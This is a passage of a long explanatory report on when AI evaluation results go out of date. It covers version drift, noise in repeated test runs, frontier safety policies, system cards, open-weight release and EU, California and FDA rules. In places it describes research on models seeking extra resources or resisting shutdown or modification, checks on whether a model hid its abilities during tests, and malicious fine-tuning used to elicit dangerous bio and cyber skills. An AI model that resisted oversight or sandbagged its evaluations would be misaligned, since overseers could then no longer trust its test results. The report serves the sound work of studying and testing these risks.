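where s(x) is the effect of the wording, r(h) of settings such as the sampling method, and g(c) of the surrounding context. None of these terms has a date. Jo and Wilson mention theories from education research in which ability changes as a learner practices, but their own experiment treats each model as fixed. For a product whose provider updates it, an evaluator needs one more term, for the version.

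### Repeated runs cannot average out a change of version

A simple example shows what a version term does to a test. An evaluator compares many products on the same test and thinks of each score as a sum:

score = lasting level of the product + effect of the current version + noise in the run.

Suppose the three parts vary independently. The products' lasting levels have a variance of 100, which corresponds to a typical spread of 10 points. Version changes contribute a variance of 25, or 5 points either way, and run noise contributes 16, or 4 points either way. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the products. With n runs of each product's current version,

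reliability = 100 / (100 + 25 + 16/n).

With one run, reliability is 100/141, or 0.71. Averaging four runs cuts the noise variance to 4 and raises reliability to 100/129, or 0.78. Averaging a thousand runs would remove almost all the noise, but reliability would still not exceed 100/125, or 0.80, because every run on a given day uses the same version and averaging does not reduce that version's effect.

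The evaluator would do better to run each product once on four different versions. Averaging then reduces both unwanted parts of the variance, and reliability rises to 100/(100 + 6.25 + 4), or 0.91, for the same number of runs. But an evaluator interested only in today's version should count the version effect as part of what the test measures. Four runs on one day then have a reliability of 125/129, or 0.97, though they are a less reliable measure of the product over time.

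Psychologists face the same problem with traits and states. Trait anxiety is how anxious a person usually is, while state anxiety is how anxious they are at the moment. A usually calm person may score high on an anxiety questionnaire just before an exam. Asking ten more questions then will measure their current anxiety more precisely but reveal little about their usual level. To measure the trait, researchers test people on several days and separate the variation between people from the variation between days.

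The parallel has limits. People's moods tend to return to their usual level, but a line of models may not have one. If each version improves on the one before, the average score of the last four will understate the next. However, a provider can keep an old version available under a dated name, while a person's past mood can't be restored.

### Kaplan's instrument for detecting change

The variances in the example are invented. To tell a real difference between versions from noise, an evaluator has to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan did this by treating a test like a laboratory scale, which a user checks by weighing the same object twice and weighing objects of known weight.

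Kaplan's test covers three tendencies, using 30 questions about extra resources or independence, 30 about whether a model accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests. Another model wrote six wordings of each question in the first two groups, and a language model classified the replies. Kaplan calls these tendencies dispositions, but they are specifically propensities, not capabilities.

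Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on and off, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. In the null test, every version of each model answered all the questions twice with nothing changed in between, so any difference was noise. On the questions about resources and independence, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 95% level in 2 of the 40 setups, as many as chance would be expected to produce. Without a null test, an evaluator might well report a 3-point difference as a change in the model.

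To study changes of known strength, Kaplan used fine-tuning on partly harmful medical advice. Every copy was trained on the same 6,000 questions, and only the share of harmful answers differed. Fine-tuning can alter a model whatever the content, so Kaplan compared the versions trained on harmful answers with the version trained on correct ones. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points.

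Kaplan used the noise to calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. On the questions about resources and independence, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Extra wordings of the same question help less, because the answers to them tend to agree. A better classifier would help little, because the one used accounted for at most 16% of the noise.

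Here is how much less often the harmful versions declined extra resources or independence, in percentage points, than the version trained on correct advice:

| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

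With reasoning on, the change became detectable only when 90% of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off it grew steadily. Readings of the model's internal activity were consistent with this. At 75% harmful data, a reading associated with seeking power had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. That reading is hard to interpret alone because training on correct advice had moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content did.

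A little reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, the difference at 75% harmful fell from 21 points to 5. In another run, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots reduced the difference from 23 points to 15, though that result is less certain. Reasoning may have this effect because the training examples contained none and so mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. It may also give the developer's earlier safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan tested neither explanation directly.

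If a company tests a model with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money, a favorable result may no longer apply, even though the model's weights are the same. In the law firm's chain of conclusions, this failure occurs at the step from test conditions to product.

Much of Kaplan's method would also work for capabilities. An evaluator could run an unmodified model twice on a chemistry test, then train copies on known shares of wrong chemistry answers to find out how large a drop the test can detect. Scoring would often be easier, because a program can check the answers to many capability tests. The questions would need to be hard enough for an improvement to show. Qwen with reasoning on gave the desired reply about 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and a model that scores 99% on a benchmark raises the same problem.

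A difference between settings means something other than a change over time. A model that grabs resources only with reasoning off still has that propensity in that setting, which should worry anyone who runs it that way. If a model solves chemistry problems only with reasoning on, it still has the capability, because success under one suitable set of conditions is enough. Kaplan's method could show that performance under fixed conditions had changed, but not whether the skill was gone or only masked.

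## How do developers and regulators decide when a result is out of date?

AI companies change their models too often to repeat every safety test after each change, so they need rules for when to retest and how long they can rely on an old result. The largest developers publish such rules in frontier safety policies, which describe how they test for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These policies began as voluntary commitments, but they have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of one such policy.

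### Anthropic's changing triggers

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without any improvement in technique, so better methods increase it just as more hardware does.

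The policy also accounted for later changes to a model. A model reached the first dangerous level if it could do one of the listed harmful things either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% as much as its training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million. Anthropic expected that anyone with that much to spend could almost certainly fine-tune away a model's refusals, so a refusal did not count as evidence that the model lacked the capability.

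These rules proved hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to the policy that in 2024 its testers finished a round three days after the three-month deadline, having used the time to improve their elicitation. Some tests that year still lacked basic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic decided that a short interval encouraged rushed work and extended it to six months. The longer interval makes each result more likely to be right when recorded, but leaves more time for it to go out of date.

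Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. The policy defined this as either a fourfold gain in effective compute on tests in risky fields or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation. Anthropic counted months because it had no way to measure how much the fine-tuning and elicitation added to a model's capabilities.

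Anthropic abandoned this design in February 2026. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model and any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those already reported. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has analyzed. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, the analysis is due within 30 days.

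The table compares these versions with OpenAI's framework:

| Policy | Time trigger | Capability trigger | Margin for later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 3 months | Fourfold effective compute | Sixfold buffer, plus work worth up to 1% of training cost |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6 months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold effective compute | Unquantified headroom and informal forecasts |
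| Anthropic, July 2026 | Report every 3–6 months | "Significantly more capable" model | No fixed amount |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No fixed interval | Plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | Test results count as a lower bound |

A Risk Report may describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, readers may be relying on seven-month-old facts before it appears. A separate analysis would give them newer information, but only if Anthropic had noticed a significant change, whereas the regular report is due even if nobody suspects one.

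### Testing when the use changes

OpenAI ties its tests mainly to launches and changes in how people can use a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant features. Under this policy, a result can therefore go out of date even if the weights have not changed.

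OpenAI's framework covers small updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes or compresses from one below its "High" danger threshold, unless it has reason to suspect such an increase. Someone has to test an update, however, to find out whether it brought one. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and experts investigate further where necessary. But an update that OpenAI wrongly assumes to be minor could go untested.

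OpenAI and Google DeepMind both once used growth in computing power to decide when to retest their models. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In its 2025 revisions, Google DeepMind replaced these figures with regular testing and an "alert threshold", a score indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

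A company may also need to run a new test before any customer can use the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. If a company waited until launch to test such a model, it could already have exposed its own computers to it.

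### Can a few tests cover the models between them?

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on the argument that evaluators don't have to test every checkpoint. If capability grows smoothly with effective compute, tests at regular intervals can show that the models in between are safe too, as long as the tests trigger a warning early enough, before a model becomes dangerous.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at effective compute D. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would raise the alarm at D/6, which it called a sixfold buffer. In the worst case, a model is just below D/6 at one test and has quadrupled its effective compute by the next. It then stands at

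4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67D,

which is past the alarm but still below the danger level. More generally, suppose effective compute grows by a factor of k between tests and better elicitation adds a gain equivalent to a further factor of g. A buffer of b is large enough if

k × g ≤ b.

With k = 4 and b = 6, g can be at most 1.5, and that margin also had to cover any training that continued while the testers worked.

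The allowance for elicitation looks small, since most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If someone discovered such a technique just after a test, and the developer then quadrupled effective compute, the combined factor would be more than 20, far above the buffer of 6. Testing every three months reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because a technique can spread in a week. A smaller buffer is enough if the testers elicit capabilities well, because techniques they have already used add nothing new after the test.

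The argument also depends on capability never falling between two tests. Otherwise a checkpoint between them could be more dangerous than either tested one, for example if later training taught the model to refuse or made it forget. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by applying its stricter standard to a model that was dangerous at any stage of training, including before it learned to refuse.

Critics of the smoothness assumption can point to tasks that require a long series of correct steps. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 20 independent steps, it finishes the task 12% of the time. That rises to 36% at 95% per step and 82% at 99%. Anthropic tracked effective compute partly through the model's average error in predicting text, which could fall gradually while success at such a task rose sharply.

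Evaluators can get early warning of a sudden jump in completed tasks by measuring the reliability of individual steps, which rises gradually. This works less well when the jump comes from outside the model, as when new harnesses sharply raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Effective compute is a property of training, so Sol's had not changed, and no trigger based on effective compute would have led to a new test.

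Anthropic eventually conceded that it could not measure its sixfold buffer. In one field, its tests had not been designed to establish a margin of that size, and its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and judged the risk small because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. The 2025 version of its policy called for informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve by the next round of testing and how the model would then score on the same tasks. The policy also included a margin in case someone stole a model in the months after testing or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products.

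Both companies also have a rule for cases where they cannot estimate a margin. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations, that it has done the same when it could not rule out a crossing. This is a sensible way to handle the weakness of claims that a model cannot do something, but it gives a company a strong incentive to find that it can rule out a crossing. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that such findings were becoming harder to make and more subjective.

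### Which weights does a system card describe?

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release. Developers often include results from other versions of the model, though readers tend to assume that every result comes from the released weights.

Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 had refused tasks or hidden its abilities during tests for dangerous capabilities. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company randomly sampled 1,000 test transcripts from the final snapshot, two partly trained snapshots and another variant. Only some of the evidence therefore came from the released version.

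Pooling transcripts across versions makes the sample larger, but the pooled result applies to the final version only if the versions behave alike. Suppose each of the four versions supplied 250 transcripts and none showed any hiding. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate is then below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If training could have changed the behavior between versions, only the final version's 250 transcripts count, and the limit rises to 3/250, or 1.2%.

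Sometimes a developer has good reason to test a version of a model other than the one it released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic gave the test to a variant with reduced safety training, which did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's framework likewise calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, even if it has to be made separately. Refusals would mask the capability, so such a variant gives better evidence of what someone could get from the model after removing its safeguards. However, it is a poorer guide to how the product will behave, and the extra training used to create it could also change the skill being tested.

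Outside testers depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 through an API over 10 business days before its release, focusing on whether the model could dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR did not set out to verify that the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy, and did not assess its alignment. The findings apply to the released model only if METR tested that same version or one with similar enough skills in the relevant areas.

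#### Borrowing a result from another model

A developer can also argue that a new model needs less testing because a stronger model has already passed. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The company made similar comparisons for two weaker models in the preceding months. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model.

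The inference is strongest when it concerns a specific capability. If Fable 5 could not carry out a particular cyberattack even with thorough elicitation, and Opus 5 is weaker at every skill the attack needs, then Opus 5 probably can't either. The inference is weaker if we know only that Opus 5 is no more capable overall, because a model can be worse on average but better at a skill the attack needs.

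The inference fails more easily for propensities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as less capable than the company's larger ones but as posing a higher alignment risk than previous Sonnet models, though the risk is still very low. In tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. Anthropic rightly tested each of these models separately for such behavior.

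For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could not simply rely on its findings for the stronger model, Mythos 5.1, because Opus 5.5 was as good or slightly better at AI research. The company also cited internal measures, which did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. On biological weapons, it argued that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had led it to conclude that Mythos 5.1 could not help design novel weapons. Later evaluators can check whether a new version overcomes those weaknesses, in which case the conclusion will need revision.

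A result borrowed from another model's evaluation can also go out of date when the original does. In July, Anthropic's case for Opus 5 relied on its finding that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low rather than very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. If those reports also cast doubt on the assessment of Fable 5, they weaken the case for Opus 5, even if neither model's weights have changed.

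#### Comparisons with older models

System cards usually compare a new model with its predecessors, and the predecessors' figures can change from one card to the next. In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it continually updates its models and had taken the figures for older ones from recent snapshots, so they might differ slightly from those in earlier cards. The recent figures suit customers deciding whether to switch, who need to compare the new model with the older one as it is now. But someone comparing the new card with an old one cannot assume that both cards' figures for the older model came from the same weights.

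Developers may also have to correct the test conditions they reported. Six days after publishing the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the token budget listed for one test from one million to unlimited. A larger budget can raise some scores considerably, so a reader who had compared that score with one from a model limited to a million tokens might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Estimating what others could train into a model

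A company that keeps a model's weights private can respond to a wrong result by retesting the model, filtering its answers, restricting fine-tuning or withdrawing the model. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights. A safety claim made before the weights are released therefore has to cover what others could train the model to do for as long as anyone uses it.

The safeguards that protect users of a private model become unreliable once its developer releases the weights. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a dangerous model might be unable to pass its safety tests if the company released it this way, because fine-tuning could easily remove the safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI asks testers to match the access an attacker would have, which means fine-tuning the model themselves if the company plans to publish its weights.

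Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, a team that included Eric Wallace and Olivia Watkins tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, an approach they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on hacking exercises that involve finding a hidden piece of text. They then ran the company's tests for severe risks on the resulting models.

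The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a private OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both fields. Gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The experiment is much better evidence about a public model than a test of the original weights would have been, because it measured what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. But the team could only use the methods, data and computing power they had. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and the same should apply to a round of malicious fine-tuning. Someone with better training data or a harness from 2026 might get stronger performance from gpt-oss than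 the team did.

As stronger open models appear, gpt-oss adds less to what an attacker could get elsewhere, so the claim that it does not advance the frontier becomes easier to defend over time. But people also keep finding better ways to train and use the same weights, which weakens the claim that nobody can raise its capabilities above a fixed danger threshold. A developer that justifies a release should make clear which of these claims it relies on.

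### When European law requires an update

The EU's AI Act has imposed obligations on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, since August 2025. The Act's timetable allows the European Commission to enforce these obligations from August 2026. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they explain in a Model Report why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

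OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out how the company applies the Code. OpenAI updates a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also runs lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed, to find out whether a new report is necessary.

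For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if any of these conditions holds:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's criteria.

The exception for unchanged capabilities can be read in two ways. Suppose someone builds a harness that triples a model's score without changing its weights. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the capability was there all along and only the evaluators' knowledge has changed, so the exception seems to apply. But if the old report's case for accepting the risks relied on the model's low score, the new score undermines it, and the general duty to update the report should take priority. The exception for an upcoming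 release also does not protect people who keep using the older model after its successor appears.

A provider following the framework must also record the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. If the record is specific (for example, "this assumes that no public harness raises the score above 40%"), an outsider can tell when the result is out of date without waiting for the next review.

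#### When does a modifier become the provider?

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on who counts as the provider after someone modifies a model. Under these, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines supply a fixed substitute. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and do not bind the courts.

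This threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to whether an old capability result still holds. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training, and work on unlearning suggests that even fewer tokens can bring back knowledge a developer tried to remove. A customer could therefore change what a model does while staying far below the threshold, and the original provider's report would describe weights the customer no longer uses.

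For the original developer, the guidelines are almost the opposite of Harding and Sharadin's view. They treat everything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, including training after release, as part of the life of the same model. Under this rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would apparently be the same model as K3, since Moonshot describes it as a post-trained version, even though it solved well over twice as many of the company's hacking tasks. The rule makes sense for assigning responsibility, because a company should not escape its duties by renaming a checkpoint, but it would be a poor reason to reuse a test score.

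California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their public frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The law therefore leaves developers much of the decision about when their own results are out of date.

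### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software that manufacturers retrain as they collect more data. Normally, a significant change to a medical device requires a new application. Since late 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

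In its December 2024 final guidance on software using AI, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for modifying its software describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It could promise to release a new version only if that version finds at least 92% of strokes in a test set that the training team has never seen. The plan would not cover using the software to detect tumors.

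A fixed minimum of this kind also catches a slow decline that a company could miss by comparing each version only with the one before. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a later device by comparing it with an existing one, the law requires the manufacturer to use the version the FDA originally cleared, not one that has since changed under a plan.

Cursor tests each checkpoint of Composer before releasing it, which resembles the testing part of such a plan, though no regulator has to approve the tests. A developer of general-purpose models could go further and commit in advance to the changes it will make, the tests it will run and the scores that would stop a release. This would work well for capabilities that users rely on, since the developer can check directly that a new version still reaches the minimum score. It is harder to do for capabilities that a model must not have.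 The stroke software has one narrow purpose and a clear standard of success, whereas a low score on a test of dangerous skills may only mean that the testers failed to elicit them.

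## What should a report state so that its capability claims stay true?

A rule for retesting is useful only if readers can tell which system the evaluator originally tested and how. The claim "The model cannot break into a company's network" leaves out both. An evaluator can include these details in the claim itself by stating the weights, the background conditions, the modification budget, the success rate and the date.

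### Building an indexed claim

Suppose an evaluator has tested a fictional model, Heron 2, on 100 simulated company networks and wants to report that the model cannot break into them.

The name "Heron 2" may refer to different weights next month, so the evaluator identifies the checkpoint by its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The conditions allow any harness and up to 10 million tokens per attempt, but no hints about the network. Because a thief could train a stolen copy, the evaluator also allows $10,000 of fine-tuning. Nobody expects a score of exactly zero, so the evaluator decides that "can" means breaking into at least half of such networks. The claim then reads:

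Checkpoint 8f3a of Heron 2 would break into fewer than half of such networks with any harness, at most 10 million tokens per attempt, and any fine-tuning that costs at most $10,000 at November 2026 prices. In tests that ended on 13 November 2026, it broke into 9 of 100 networks with the best of four harnesses and two training methods.

A better harness could show that the first sentence was false all along, but the second would still be true.

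The first sentence can also be put in symbols. Let w be the tested weights, T_b(w) all the weights that training within budget b could produce from them (including w itself), and C the permitted conditions. If S(w′,c) is the success rate of weights w′ under conditions c, then

R(b,C) = the largest S(w′,c) for any w′ in T_b(w) and any c in C.

The model can do the task, relative to these indices, if R(b,C) is at least the required rate s. A budget of zero gives the model's present ability, while an unlimited budget again implies that every network of the same size can do everything.

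A bigger budget or a wider range of conditions can raise R but never lower it. If Heron 2 cannot do the task with $10,000 of training, it cannot do it with $1,000 either, but whether it could with $100,000 needs a new test. These rules settle most of the cases in which one index changes:

| What changes | The claim that Heron 2 cannot do the task |
|---|---|
| The developer releases Heron 2.1 | Untested for the new weights |
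| The developer renames the same weights | Survives |
| The token limit falls to 1 million | Survives |
| The token limit rises to 50 million | Untested |
| A new harness gets the same weights to 60% within the limits | Fails, and was false from the start |
| The budget falls to $1,000 | Survives |
| The budget rises to $100,000 | Untested |
| The required success rate rises to 80% | Survives |
| The required success rate falls to 2% | Fails on the existing results |
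| A year passes and nothing else changes | Survives, but the search is a year old |

The date does not appear in the formula, because R depends on weights that stay the same. Readers need the date to know how far the search for good conditions had got. The budget needs a date because prices change. If the price of computing power halves, $10,000 buys twice as much training. An evaluator can remove this dependence on the date by fixing the prices, as in the example, or by stating the budget as an amount of computation.

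Besides the budget and the success rate, the evaluator should report how many attempts the model made on each network and how its successes were spread. As with pass@k, an attacker who can try many times may have a much higher than 9% chance of succeeding at least once.

### A report that dates its own claim

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put a date in their title, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

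Hong and colleagues state their conclusion in the past tense and limit it to mid-2025 models. They name the model families, give the study's dates and explain that the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They also warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or the effect of models with better tools built around them.

The date "mid-2025" is still imprecise because the available models changed during the study. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The result also does not establish that models did not help, because so few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a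 plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Shortening the finding to "AI does not help novices in the lab" omits both the date and this uncertainty.

### When the same identifier gives different results

An evaluator who tests a model through a provider's API cannot compute a hash of its weights. The best available substitute is usually a dated snapshot, a version that the provider intends to keep fixed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested the stability of one such snapshot, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, by asking it how much to invest in a startup in September 2025 and again a year later. Both rounds used the same set of prompts, which differed from one another only in the founder's name, pronouns and university.

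The pattern of nine effects, such as the extra money for founders from elite universities, differed between the two years by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), though no single effect changed clearly enough to pass the strictest test. A repeat five weeks after the second round showed no detectable change, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation. Facchini could not establish the cause. OpenAI's documentation mentions infrastructure changes a few times a year that can alter a model's output, and the 2025 records lack the label showing which model answered.

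The study concerns a propensity, and a skill might have stayed the same. Still, the study shows that a version name may not specify everything that affects a result. Evaluators who use an API should save the model label returned with each response and keep some test items to rerun later as a check. Facchini wants providers to identify the exact version in every response.

### What existing formats record

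Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019, when a typical subject was a classifier that detected smiles in photographs. Their template has fields for the model's date, version, intended uses and test results. It predates the practice of searching for prompts and harnesses that get the best performance from a model, and has no field for describing that search.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a much more demanding standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. A developer must state which versions it tested and whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, full credit requires an estimate of how the tested and released versions differ in capability. The developer must also describe its prompts, tools, token limits, attempts to get around safeguards, and the data for any fine-tuning. The standard has no item for an expiry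 date, but it does call for predictions about performance in the near future and for the findings that would prove the report's conclusions wrong.

Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card with four items: what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether other theories of capability give the same result. The card helps readers understand what a score measures, but an evaluator could complete all four items without identifying the checkpoint or giving a date.

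*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same name for something different, an online tool that gathers published results on 5,816 models into a common format. The tool matches different names for the same model and flags missing settings. Developers can also state whether a model or benchmark is still maintained or has a successor.

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) proposes a short "model-currency statement" for research papers. The statement gives the exact model, the dates of the tests, any successors since then, and the date or event that will trigger the next review.

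| Format | Version | Checkpoint tested | Elicitation effort | Fine-tuning effort | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Yes | No separate item | No | No | No |
| STREAM | Yes | Yes, compared with the released one | Methods and limits | Data used | No |
| Jo and Wilson | No | No | Only as a source of variation | No | No |
| Reuel and colleagues | Yes | If the source gives it | Some settings | Not among the basic settings | Status, no date |
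| Iacono | Yes | Exact snapshot | Settings and tools | No separate item | Review date or event |

None of these formats requires a report to state a modification budget. STREAM comes closest, but a developer could describe its fine-tuning data without stating how much the training cost or how much more an attacker could afford to spend.

Evaluators often leave out basic details. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, though some of those settings may appear in papers and be missing only from the leaderboards in their collection. The field for whether a model or benchmark is still current was empty throughout, because it relies on developers to volunteer the information. In a deliberately varied sample of 40 studies, Iacono found only seven that identified the model precisely.

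### Should results expire?

According to ETS's *TOEFL iBT* page, a score on this test of academic English is valid for two years after the test date. ETS Global's *Why are TOEIC test scores valid for two years?* explains that the TOEIC, a related test, has the same rule because it measures proficiency at a given time, and a person's English can improve or deteriorate depending on whether they keep using it.

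ETS cannot track how each person's English changes after the test, so it uses elapsed time as a proxy. The rule is crude, since scores expire after the same length of time for a person who moves to London and one who never speaks English again. After a score expires, it is still true that the person earned it, but ETS no longer vouches for it as a guide to their current English.

A stored checkpoint's weights do not fade through disuse, as a person's English can, so a finding that the checkpoint can do a task under stated conditions needs no expiry date. A finding that it cannot do a task becomes less reliable with age because elicitation methods may improve. Findings about a product that a provider controls also become less reliable with age, because the provider may change the product without customers seeing it.

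Facchini argues that changes to the model should trigger new audits, whereas New York City's rule lets a bias audit of hiring software count for up to a year. A change can trigger an audit only if someone notices it, and Facchini's review of six companies' documents found no contract that promised a stable model or advance notice of changes. This is a good reason to set a deadline for the next review as well.

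How soon that date should come depends on how often relevant changes occur. If unannounced changes arrive independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is

e^(−λt).

With three changes a year, the chance that none has occurred is 78% after one month but only 5% after a year. If only one change in ten affects the capability, the rate of relevant changes, λ, falls to 0.3 a year, and the chance of none after a year is 74%. An annual review may therefore be reasonable for a robust skill but far too late for a result that depends on small details of how the provider runs the model.

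A change need not invalidate every result. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, describes a register in which each piece of evidence has a review date, an optional expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, the evidence may be unaffected, need a person to confirm it, or need a new test, depending on the component and the size of the change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) likewise recommends rechecking only the steps of an argument that an update affects. A new version of Heron 2 would require new runs, but the evaluator could reuse the simulated networks and the scoring rules.

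Some conclusions depend less on the model than others do. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) points out that the model behind a tutoring product may change quickly while the product's teaching methods, such as practice questions and feedback on errors, stay much the same. A finding about those methods may stay true longer than a finding about how often the tutor's answers are right.

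When nobody knows whether a change matters, someone has to bear the burden of proof. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for software tools used in developing aircraft systems. Under DO-330, a relevant change invalidates a tool's earlier approval unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds. Putting the burden on the developer in this way suits claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because the developer knows what it changed and outsiders usually don't. For a low-stakes skill, meeting that burden could be more trouble than an occasional mistake.

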